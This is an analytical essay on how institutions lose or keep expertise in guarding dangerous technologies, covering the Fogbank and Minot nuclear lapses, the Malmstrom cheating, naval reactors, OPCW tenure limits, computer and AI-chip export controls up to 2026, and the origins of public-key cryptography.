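In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, the agency found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. A rushed effort failed to fix them in time, and the first warhead came a year late, in September 2008. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an idle assembly plant ready. That is about 2% of the $3.1 billion the agency then expected the whole programme to cost, though the agency changed its accounting so often that the total is only a rough guide.

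GAO blamed management for the Fogbank delay at least as much as the forgetting that people often emphasise. The plant's opening and the programme were delayed by almost exactly the same length of time, and the auditors thought NNSA might have avoided the delay and the extra cost by following its own plan. Still, an agency with experienced staff would not have needed two years to relearn the process, so the plant's late opening would have mattered much less. Better records alone might not have been enough, because Los Alamos later concluded that the original makers had not fully understood why their process worked.

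The agency did recover the skill. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, agreed that NNSA had managed the production badly but considered the concerns resolved by mid-2009. So a state with money, a pilot plant and a finished example to compare against needed about eight years to recover one lost skill, and was lucky that it could wait that long.

### Six missiles at Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with twelve cruise missiles under its wings. Everyone involved thought all twelve carried harmless payloads, but six had nuclear warheads.

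The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) found that staff at Minot had changed which missiles were to fly, but the work sheets that crews used day to day still listed the old ones. Four groups should then have checked the payloads: the crew that opened the store, the crew that towed the missiles out, the crew chief at the aircraft, and the flight crew. None did so properly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the officer who made the last check looked at only one of the two racks, which happened to be the one without nuclear warheads. The missiles then sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads. In all, the warheads were missing for about 36 hours before anyone noticed.

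An organisation chart can show that there are four checks, but not how often crews skip them. If each check fails one time in 100, independently of the others, all four fail together one time in 100 million. If each crew instead skips its check half the time because it assumes that the missiles are harmless, all four fail together one time in 16.

The crews had adopted these practices gradually. The first check was supposed to take about 45 minutes and finish before anything else began, but to save time, crews had started hitching up the trailer during the check. Minot had once marked harmless missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 it was using a sheet of paper instead. The Air Force had also dropped the rule that each crew sign for bomber weapons by serial number. Inspectors missed all of this, partly because an inspection could involve as few as one aircraft.

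To find the deeper cause, the board looked at who in each headquarters worked full time on nuclear weapons. The table lists the most senior such person in each.

| Headquarters | 1990 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic bomber and missile command | Four-star general | Colonel |
| Joint Staff | Two-star officer | Colonel or navy captain |
| Air Staff | Two-star general | Colonel |
| Navy Staff | One-star admiral | Mid-level civil servant |

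The Air Force had taken its bombers off nuclear alert in 1991 and abolished the Strategic Air Command, which had run them, in 1992. B-52 crews told the board that they now spent 5% to 20% of their time on the nuclear mission, and most of those who handled bomber weapons had never stood a nuclear alert. An advisory committee had warned in 1995 that the Air Force would run out of experienced people unless it deliberately replaced them. Twelve years later, most of them had left. This took less than a work generation because military staff turn over quickly.

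The board thought there were good reasons for most of the individual changes. The Cold War had ended and the arsenal was shrinking, so much of the relaxation was justified. The mistake was to take less care with the weapons that remained.

A second inquiry, led by the former defence secretary James Schlesinger, produced the *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons* (2008). It blamed the Air Force's leaders for devaluing the nuclear mission and the people who performed it. Young missile officers, for example, spent the rest of their careers in space operations, and as a result few experienced missile officers reached senior rank. The task force wanted promotion paths for nuclear specialists and a single command responsible for the whole mission. In response, the Air Force created a Global Strike Command for its bombers and long-range missiles. By then, according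 to Arms Control Today, the Air Force's top civilian and top officer had both lost their jobs.

But many of the people who diagnosed decline also wanted more support for the nuclear mission, as did the designers who opposed a test ban. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations*, the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen complained that Schlesinger's group had gone from fixing a handling problem to promoting nuclear weapons. Anyone could verify the missing signatures and skipped checks, but the group's interest in more support is a reason for more caution about the broader claim that the whole enterprise was eroding.

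### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

Inspections multiplied after Minot. When the Defense Science Board looked again three and a half years later, it found progress but recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units (Kristensen, *Defense Science Board*).

At about the same time, launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were cheating on their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators found out by accident when they searched officers' phones for evidence about drugs and came across messages with test answers, dating back to November 2011. The inquiry covered 100 officers and cleared nine. Stars and Stripes' *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* reported that about half of the base's launch officers were implicated.

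Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who ran Global Strike Command, told a Defense Department briefing in March 2014 that these officers were bright people who would have reached the 90% pass mark without cheating. But commanders had come to expect 100% and in some cases used the scores alone to decide promotions. Wilson blamed micromanagement, constant inspection and a fear that any error could end a career. The Observer-Reporter recounts that the investigators also found leaders had tacitly condoned some rule-bending while demanding integrity.

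So Malmstrom was a failure of honesty more than of skill. But it ruined the main way to measure skill, because commanders could not tell from perfect scores which officers knew the material.

The reforms after Minot may have contributed to the cheating. In 2008 the board asked the Air Force to sustain a "no defects" culture, without foreseeing how tighter discipline would affect a test that decided careers. In 2014 Wilson blamed the pursuit of a "zero-defect standard" for what had gone wrong. The link is plausible but unproven, because former launch officers told reporters that cheating went back decades.

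The Air Force removed nine commanders and other leaders, and the head of the wing resigned. The Air Force also promised to put less weight on classroom tests and more on performance in the field, and to give crew commanders more responsibility. After six years of repair, further reviews that year still found systemic problems from a lack of focus and resources, as summarised in the U.S. Air Force's *DOD, Air Force nuclear force reviews consistent with force improvement efforts* (2014). The Pentagon then planned to spend several billion dollars more over five years.

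### The naval reactor programme

The US Navy has done better with both its warheads and the reactors that power its submarines and aircraft carriers. On warheads, Schlesinger's final report found inattention across the Defense Department but credible stewardship in the Navy, according to Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009). The reactors are the more interesting case because their safety depends on what thousands of young operators do every day.

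Admiral Hyman Rickover built up the programme from the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. His long tenure proves little about institutions, since one exceptional person can hold together an organisation that later falls apart, so the programme's record after he left is a better test. In 1982 President Reagan signed an order, which Congress later wrote into law, giving the director an eight-year term, four-star rank if the director is a serving officer, and authority in both the Navy and the Energy Department. Military officers usually change jobs every two or three years and can be gone before the effects of neglect appear, but a director who stays for eight years will probably have to deal with them. Six directors have succeeded Rickover and since left, and four of them served roughly the full term.

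The programme also chooses and trains its people with unusual care. The director still interviews officer candidates in person, as Rickover did. Those accepted spend about six months in the classroom and another six learning to operate a working reactor before they join a ship. Examiners from outside the ship regularly test each crew at sea.

American naval reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years, and the Navy says that it has never had a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. Weinberg took a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years from the Rasmussen study. At that rate, there would be about a 70% chance of no meltdown in 7,000 reactor-years, so the record can't show that the Navy does better. The record is much more impressive compared with an estimate made after Three Mile Island, which gave even odds of a similar incident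 every 400 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of 7,000 reactor-years without one would be less than 1 in 100,000. The comparison is loose because naval reactors are smaller than commercial ones and much about them is secret, but the gap is too big for luck to explain.

The programme has had lapses too. In 2007, the year of the Minot flight, the Navy found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped required checks on the reactor's cooling water and falsified the records. In 2014, a few weeks after the Malmstrom scandal broke, the Navy discovered that dozens of sailors who trained reactor operators in South Carolina had been sharing exam answers, and expelled at least 34 from the programme. It learned of the cheating from a sailor who had been offered the answers and reported it, whereas the cheating at Malmstrom was discovered through an unrelated drug investigation.

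### Inspectors who must leave after seven years

The Navy lengthened its director's term to keep experience at the top. By contrast, the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has policed the ban on those weapons since 1997, decided that it should not offer careers and limited most professional staff, including inspectors, to seven years. They wanted to share the posts among more countries and to prevent an entrenched bureaucracy that might develop its own interests or grow too close to those it inspected.

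If inspectors arrive at a steady rate and all stay the full seven years, a seventh of them leave every year and the average inspector has served for three and a half. The inspectorate turns over almost three times in an ordinary work generation. No inspector could serve the ten years that weapons designers thought necessary for their own craft. Inspecting is a different job, and many recruits bring experience from armies or the chemical industry, but that experience gets scarcer as states destroy their weapons and the people who handled them retire.

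The member states came to see this as a problem. In 2011, with large American and Russian stockpiles still awaiting destruction, they allowed the director-general to keep some staff beyond the limit. The OPCW also rehired former inspectors, including for its mission to remove Syria's chemical weapons from 2013. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, some 72,000 tonnes. The OPCW therefore did its main job despite the limit, partly by making exceptions to it.

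It is harder to say whether the tenure limit prevented capture, because nobody can measure influence that never developed. A tenure limit keeps inspectors from getting too comfortable, but it does nothing about member governments, which control the budget and the top job. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove the organisation's first director-general, José Bustani, about a year into his second four-year term.

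### Was the guard ever better?

No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, which is the best single fact against the claim of decay. This record rules out very high risks, but it is compatible with some that most people would find intolerable. If the chance of an accidental detonation were *r* per year, the probability of having none in the 81 years since 1945 would be about e^(−81*r*). That probability is still 5% when *r* is 3.7%, or one detonation every 27 years on average.

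Less extreme accidents are better evidence, and they don't show a simple decline over time. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Most happened before 1969, when the nuclear mission had all the status and attention that later investigators wanted to restore. In 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding.

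The crews of that era were flawed guardians too. *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986) cited a 1980 survey in which 27% of American military personnel had used drugs in the previous month. In one army nuclear missile battalion, a married couple who sold marijuana told investigators that 125 others in the unit used it. *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High* (Dumas, 2001) found that the armed forces permanently removed almost 20,000 people from nuclear duty for drug abuse between 1975 and 1990, or more than 1,200 a year. That number partly reflects good screening, since without testing the forces would have caught fewer users. Both papers also describe the boredom of guarding weapons that nobody ever uses, which was as bad when the mission had prestige as it was afterwards.

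The record looks better since 1980 largely because the hazard shrank. Engineers built safer warheads, bombers had already stopped flying routine patrols with live weapons in 1968, and the American stockpile fell from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 3,700, an eightfold drop in Weinberg's *N*. Even if carelessness had doubled the risk per weapon, the total risk would have fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. The Air Force paid less attention to nuclear weapons after 1991, but the weapons may well have become safer over the same years.

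The guardians repaired much of what went wrong, which also counts against the claim. NNSA made Fogbank again, and the Air Force reorganised twice. But the repairs came only after public embarrassment. The Defense Science Board counted at least a decade of credible warnings before the Minot flight, with little lasting response. The Board called the flight a potential "just-in-time rescue" because it caused alarm without causing harm, but a regime can rely on such rescues only if its first serious failure is harmless.

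### The weapons workforce since 2025

Governments can also remove skilled people much faster than retirement does. NNSA has fewer than 2,000 federal employees, who supervise about 60,000 contractors at the laboratories and plants. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed up to 350 of the federal employees as part of its effort to shrink the government, according to the Associated Press, and the agency reversed all but 28 of the dismissals within days. Managers struggled to reach some of the people they wanted back because those employees' work email had already been cut off. More than 130 others accepted an offer to resign.

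During the government shutdown that October, the agency sent about 1,400 employees home without pay and kept fewer than 400. For a few weeks it had roughly one federal supervisor at work for every 150 contractors, instead of the usual one for every 30 or so. The shutdown probably did little lasting damage, because people keep their skills through a few weeks away. The dismissals could have done more. They affected probationary staff, who were new to their posts, and an ageing workforce needs recruits to pass its skills on to.

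## Export controls on computers and chips, from 1949 to 2026

Highly enriched uranium has few uses outside the nuclear industry, so governments can restrict it without affecting many buyers. Fast computers are harder to restrict, because a machine that can simulate a warhead can also forecast the weather, and its maker wants to sell as many as possible. The competent few in this case are the handful of firms that can build the best hardware. Their main regulator in the United States is an office of the Commerce Department, known since 2002 as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It has to keep the most dangerous hardware from rival states while allowing the rest of the trade, and the line between the two moves as computers get faster.

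### How an export licence works

Suppose that an American firm wanted to sell a computer to a buyer in China in 1997. It had to answer four questions:

1. **Is the product on the control list?** The list covers goods with both civilian and military uses, from machine tools to computers.
2. **Is it above the technical threshold?** For computers the measure was MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This is a top speed calculated from the design, and a real machine can do much worse on a particular job.
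3. **Which class does the buyer's country belong to?** From January 1996 there were four. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while the government essentially banned sales to countries such as Iran and Libya. China was in the third class, with Russia, India, Israel and 46 others.
4. **Who is the buyer?** A civilian buyer in China could have a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. For a military buyer the limit was 2,000.

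If the sale needed a licence, the firm applied to Commerce, which consulted the departments of Defense, State and Energy. American officials could later visit the buyer to check the machine. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) said that a visit could confirm where a computer was but not how it was being used, and that China had not allowed such visits.

The weak point is that the exporter answers the questions itself. Exporters sometimes couldn't tell a civilian Chinese buyer from a military one without information that only the American government had. They could also misjudge buyers in Russia. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million.

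### CoCom and the milling machines

American export controls achieve little if a Japanese or German firm will sell the same thing. So in 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* describes it as a gentlemen's understanding rather than a treaty. Its membership grew to all the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members kept common lists of controlled items, and none could sell a listed item to the bloc unless all the others agreed.

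Because CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, every member had a veto, and the United States used its veto the most. A CIA assessment found that the unanimity rule made CoCom stronger when members agreed about what to control, but let any one of them stop it from acting when their trade and security interests diverged. The agency thought that CoCom's greatest limitation was perhaps its reliance on exporters to report their own sales.

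CoCom became stricter when it was about 30 years old, or one and a half work generations, so it did not simply weaken with age. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded the other members to stop granting exceptions to the general embargo for exports to the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies.

The most famous breach of CoCom's controls began in 1981, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, sold the Soviet Union four milling machines for about $17 million. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, each was two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across by moving along nine axes at once. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, provided the computer controls. CoCom banned the sale of such machines because smoother propellers make submarines quieter. Toshiba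 Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model for civilian use. CoCom learned of the deal only in late 1985, from a letter by an employee of a trading company involved in it. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and at first accepted its denials.

In 1988, a Tokyo court convicted the company and two executives, fined the company 2 million yen (about $16,000), and suspended the executives' sentences. American officials had initially blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines but later contradicted one another about whether the propellers had improved before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Japan and Norway admitted that their penalties had been too weak and strengthened their laws, according to an American statement in CIA files (1987).

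Norwegian police meanwhile discovered that the four machines were a small part of the illegal sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported their finding that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Many went to military plants. Without the letter, CoCom would have appeared much more effective than it was.

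It is hard to judge whether CoCom worked despite these leaks. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, cites the woeful state of Soviet-bloc technology after 1989 as evidence of CoCom's impact. But central planning would have held Soviet computing back even with open trade, and nobody knows how much of the lag the embargo caused.

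CoCom closed on 31 March 1994 because its target had disappeared and members could not agree on a new one. Much of this relaxation was justified. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996 with looser rules. By 2002 it had 33 members, including Russia. They agree on a common control list by consensus, but each government makes its own licensing decisions, which the others cannot veto. A member can even sell an item that another has just refused to sell to the same buyer. If one government weakens its controls, the others can do little through Wassenaar except object.

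### A threshold that rose 95-fold

Supercomputers were easy to control at first, because there were very few and American firms built almost all of them. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the other main producer, agreed on how to handle sales to third countries. By the 1990s ordinary processors were catching up with supercomputers, and the US government kept raising the speed above which a computer needed a licence. It was also losing control of encryption software during this period.

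The limit rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 190,000 in 2002, but the categories of buyer changed in between. For a fairer comparison, the table gives the limit for one kind of buyer throughout, a military buyer in a country such as China or Russia. The figures come from a GAO official's testimony, *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) and GAO reports. Dates from 1999 onwards are announcement dates, and some changes took effect months later.

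| Date | Limit without a licence (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 3.3 times |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 1.9 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 2.2 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in six years, doubling about every 11 months on average. The limit for civilian buyers, which started at 7,000 and merged with the military one in August 2000, doubled about every 15 months. Neither average describes the pace well, because the limit stayed the same for three and a half years and then rose in five steps over 30 months.

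Licensing shrank too. Johnson testified that applications for all goods with both civilian and military uses had fallen from about 100,000 a year to about 12,000 in a decade, as the government shortened its list after the Cold War. The number of computer licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Fewer applications should have left more time for checking on buyers, but in January 2002 Commerce still had more than 700 checks outstanding in China, where the Chinese government decided when inspectors could come. (Some of the 700 concerned computers that were no longer fast enough to need a licence.)

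The government defended the increases by arguing that if buyers could get equivalent machines from foreign suppliers, the controls would only reduce American firms' sales. Its main evidence in 1996 was a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. GAO found that the study lacked evidence for this. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and had to follow American rules, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. Officials also could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 if computers below 4,000 could not be controlled.

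By 2002 the government was relying on a forecast from the computer industry, whose trade coalition had asked for the increase in the export threshold. The government told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which together reached about 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early that year, and it named ten companies that would make them. GAO's auditors contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was doing so (*Export Controls*, 2002). The Commerce Department could have tested the forecast with a formal study of foreign supply, but officials told GAO that industry "had made its case informally", and senior officials said that the department could not afford such studies. An agency that depends on the firms it regulates to tell it how strict to be has lost some of its independence, even if the firms are right.

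The better argument was about *clustering*, linking many small computers to work on one problem. The 1998 GAO report had mentioned it as a long-term worry. Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had already built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy, when the licence limit was 28,000. A research centre in India had one. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective, since people could buy ordinary computers without a licence and link them together.

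Government experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Scientists at Los Alamos said that a cluster was easier to build than to run because, without a manufacturer's software, people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis found that clusters did not match purpose-built machines. The State Department replied that clusters could handle the vast majority of tasks, and that Los Alamos and Livermore were moving their own work to clusters.

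GAO therefore thought that the controls were failing, but that the government had no good case for relaxing them. The law required the president to assess what foreign armies could do with faster computers, and none of the reports did so properly. The omission was serious because machines of 190,000 MTOPS or less met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. Defense officials said that the threshold had been based on the market and on what they thought they could control. By then it followed the computer industry and no longer had much to do with military danger.

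Even so, the government was right to raise the limit. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the military limit of 1996, so keeping the old limit would have meant requiring export licenses for ordinary office computers. The State Department was also right about clusters, which within a few years made up most of the world's 500 fastest computers. The last increase came too early and for a poor reason, as Itanium servers never became common. The spread of fast computers explains why the government had to raise the limit, but the missing studies are a sign that the control regime was also weakening from within.

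Other countries also relaxed their limits. When the United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS, the Wassenaar limit was still 28,000, and some members complained that Washington had acted alone. But the Commerce Department said that most members wanted no limit on computers. The members adopted 190,000 in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records the United States applying it more generally a year later. The government replaced MTOPS with a new measure in 2006, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the report to Congress left out required analysis.

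### Chips designed to fit under the limit

In the 1990s many firms could assemble a fast computer from ordinary parts, but the chips that train AI models depend on far fewer companies. Nvidia in California designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build.

On 7 October 2022 Commerce began to require licences, which it would normally refuse, for exports of the best AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it had both a computing power score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that ran at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score, later called *total processing performance*, multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600. About a month later, Nvidia was offering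 Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but links that ran at 400.

Commerce closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the test of link speed and added a limit on computing power per square millimetre, to stop firms getting round the rule by joining many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a performance score of 2,368, just under the new limit of 2,400 for chips of its type. The H20 was weak for training new models, but its fast memory made it good at running finished ones.

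| Nvidia chip | Score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence required from October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,832 | Licence required from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | No licence required until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | No licence required until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | No licence required until April 2025, licences granted from that summer |
| H200 | 15,832 | Licences possible from January 2026 |

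The year in which Nvidia could freely sell the A800 and H800 to China mattered a great deal. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and the model drew attention in late 2024 for matching American models at low cost. Still, the US government tightened this rule within a year of seeing how industry had avoided it, whereas it had only ever loosened the earlier control by raising the MTOPS limit.

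### Smuggling and rented computers

Buyers who could not get the best chips legally could smuggle them. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little is known about the smuggling. In a typical scheme, a shell company in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore orders servers for a local data centre and then sends them on to China. An official who visits the data centre months later may find no servers or only dummy ones.

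Renting computing power was simpler, and it was legal. The Commerce Department advised in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that engineers from one Chinese firm had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on rented servers, and taken the results home.

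In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to deal with both kinds of diversion. The rule divided the world's countries into classes, as the old computer controls had. Close allies could buy freely, most other countries faced limits on how many chips they could buy, and China and other arms-embargoed countries remained shut out. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Industry and several allied governments objected, and two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

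### From the H20 to the H200

American policy on direct sales changed several times in the following year. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which amounted to a ban. In July it reversed that decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which scores almost seven times as high as the H20, in return for 25%. The same day, the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

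The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into the regulations in January. Commerce would consider applications case by case for chips with a score below 21,000, provided that, among other conditions, the volume sold to China did not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. Exporters still needed a licence, whereas after the limit increases of 2000 to 2002, computers below the limit could go to China without one.

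Supporters of the sales argued that Chinese developers who used American chips would stay dependent on American software, and that refusing them would leave the market to Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. This is a serious argument, and if it is right, the relaxation was justified. But the government had spent three years arguing that chips like the H200 were a military danger, and it did not publish an analysis showing that the danger had shrunk. It also takes a quarter of the proceeds, which will make it harder for its licensing office to refuse sales, whatever the evidence.

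Reuters reported in August 2025 that turmoil at BIS had stalled thousands of licence applications, and an American official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years.

### The rule on overseas data centres

In November 2026 the government finally closed most of the rental route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November, and BIS released the rule's text for public inspection the next day. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirm that the rule took effect on 19 November, when it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Some reports give a later date because data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90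 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule requires a licence for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another arms-embargoed country. Significant means a combined score above 12 million, or about 760 H200s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that leading laboratories use to train a model. Data centres that work as one linked system count together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings.

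The government also extended licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips might be diverted from there, but it exempted American-owned buyers. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule 18 months after saying it would not enforce the rule.

The Commerce Department had treated rented computing as outside its control for almost 18 years, nearly a whole work generation. This was harmless in 2009, when few people could do anything dangerous with a rented computer, but the advice stayed in place after that changed. The new rule still depends on what an exporter knows about its customer's customers, the same weakness the CIA had seen in CoCom.

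Another oddity is that the bureau said in its own announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. If the bureau has to issue rules that others write, it has presumably lost some authority. Morrison Foerster nevertheless sees a clear long-term trend towards stricter controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". The H200 decision is a large exception, but the November rule is the strongest sign so far that a government can tighten chip controls again after loosening them.

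### Do the controls still bind?

People at Chinese AI companies have repeatedly said they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In November 2025 Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, said it would spend less than planned that year because it could not get enough AI chips. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used up most of the company's computing power and left little for research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years at 20% at most.

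Tencent's reduced spending is better evidence than the interviews, because executives who want the controls lifted have a reason to complain about them. But the US controls were not the only cause, since Beijing was willing to accept a shortage for the sake of its own chip industry. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese regulators urged companies not to buy the chip, and in early 2026 Chinese customs held up the first H200s.

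China's chip industry has grown quickly. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang had a reason to overstate the loss, since he wanted permission to sell there, and Nvidia's sales to China don't include smuggled chips, but Chinese suppliers clearly gained customers. Huawei has also returned to clustering, the 1990s technique of linking many processors to work as one machine. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that it could outperform Nvidia's best comparable system of the time while using roughly four times as much power. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power use may be acceptable.

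It is less clear whether the controls caused this substitution. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips, and in late 2025 it told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips even though the United States was again willing to sell. China would probably have tried to replace Nvidia anyway. The controls made the effort more urgent and led private companies that had preferred Nvidia to accept worse chips and help improve them.

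The size of that effect depends on what limits Chinese production. If Huawei lacked customers, keeping Nvidia out would bring it the orders and experience it needs, and the controls would backfire. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, keeping Nvidia out adds few Huawei chips, at least for some years, and leaves China with less computing power. The evidence up to early 2026 favours the second possibility. Chinese factories had trouble producing enough advanced chips and the fast memory they need, largely because of separate controls on manufacturing equipment. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, falling to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster.

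The chip controls therefore depend on the equipment controls. ASML's most advanced machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The company has never delivered one to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the licence for the first shipment in 2019. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a working prototype of such a machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype had not yet produced a usable chip. The Chinese government wanted it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. By that estimate, the equipment control would have held for about eleven years.

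## Cryptography: the end of a government monopoly on knowledge

Encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, is a method, so inspectors can't search for it as they can for a chip or a milling machine. Anyone who has learned it can carry it across a border in their head. After the Second World War, the competent minority consisted of a few government agencies, chiefly the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and GCHQ in Britain, which read foreign governments' messages and protected those of their own governments. The NSA also helped control exports by advising the State Department on which encryption products American firms could sell abroad.

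For about 30 years these agencies had a near-monopoly on strong encryption, partly because hardly anyone else wanted it. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes a post-war market in which the few commercial makers sold mostly to governments. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became NSA director in 1977, recalled in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) that the only other early buyers were drug dealers. The agencies' hold looked stronger than it was because few outsiders had tried to break the monopoly.

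### What public-key cryptography made possible

A cipher scrambles a message with a *key*, which is a secret number. Until the 1970s the sender and the reader needed the same key, so somebody had to deliver it in advance, often by courier. A network of *n* users needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys if every pair has its own, which is 499,500 keys for 1,000 users and about 500 billion for a million. Couriers are practical for an army, which can pay for them, but not for a shop that would have to send one to every new customer.

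Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) proposed a way round this. In *public-key cryptography*, each user has two related keys, publishing one and keeping the other secret. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the holder of the secret key can unscramble it. Working out the secret key from the published one is possible in principle but would take far too long. A related technique lets the holder sign a message with a signature that anyone can check but nobody else can forge. Strangers could now communicate securely without a courier or an organisation behind them.

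Diffie and Hellman, both at Stanford, described a working method for agreeing on a shared key in public, but left the full two-key system largely an open problem. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT solved it in 1977 with RSA. When Scientific American described the system that August, 7,000 people wrote in for the technical report. The NSA might have prevented this, since it was reviewing applications to the National Science Foundation, which funded Rivest. But Rivest's proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat", according to an internal NSA history quoted in Stanford Magazine.

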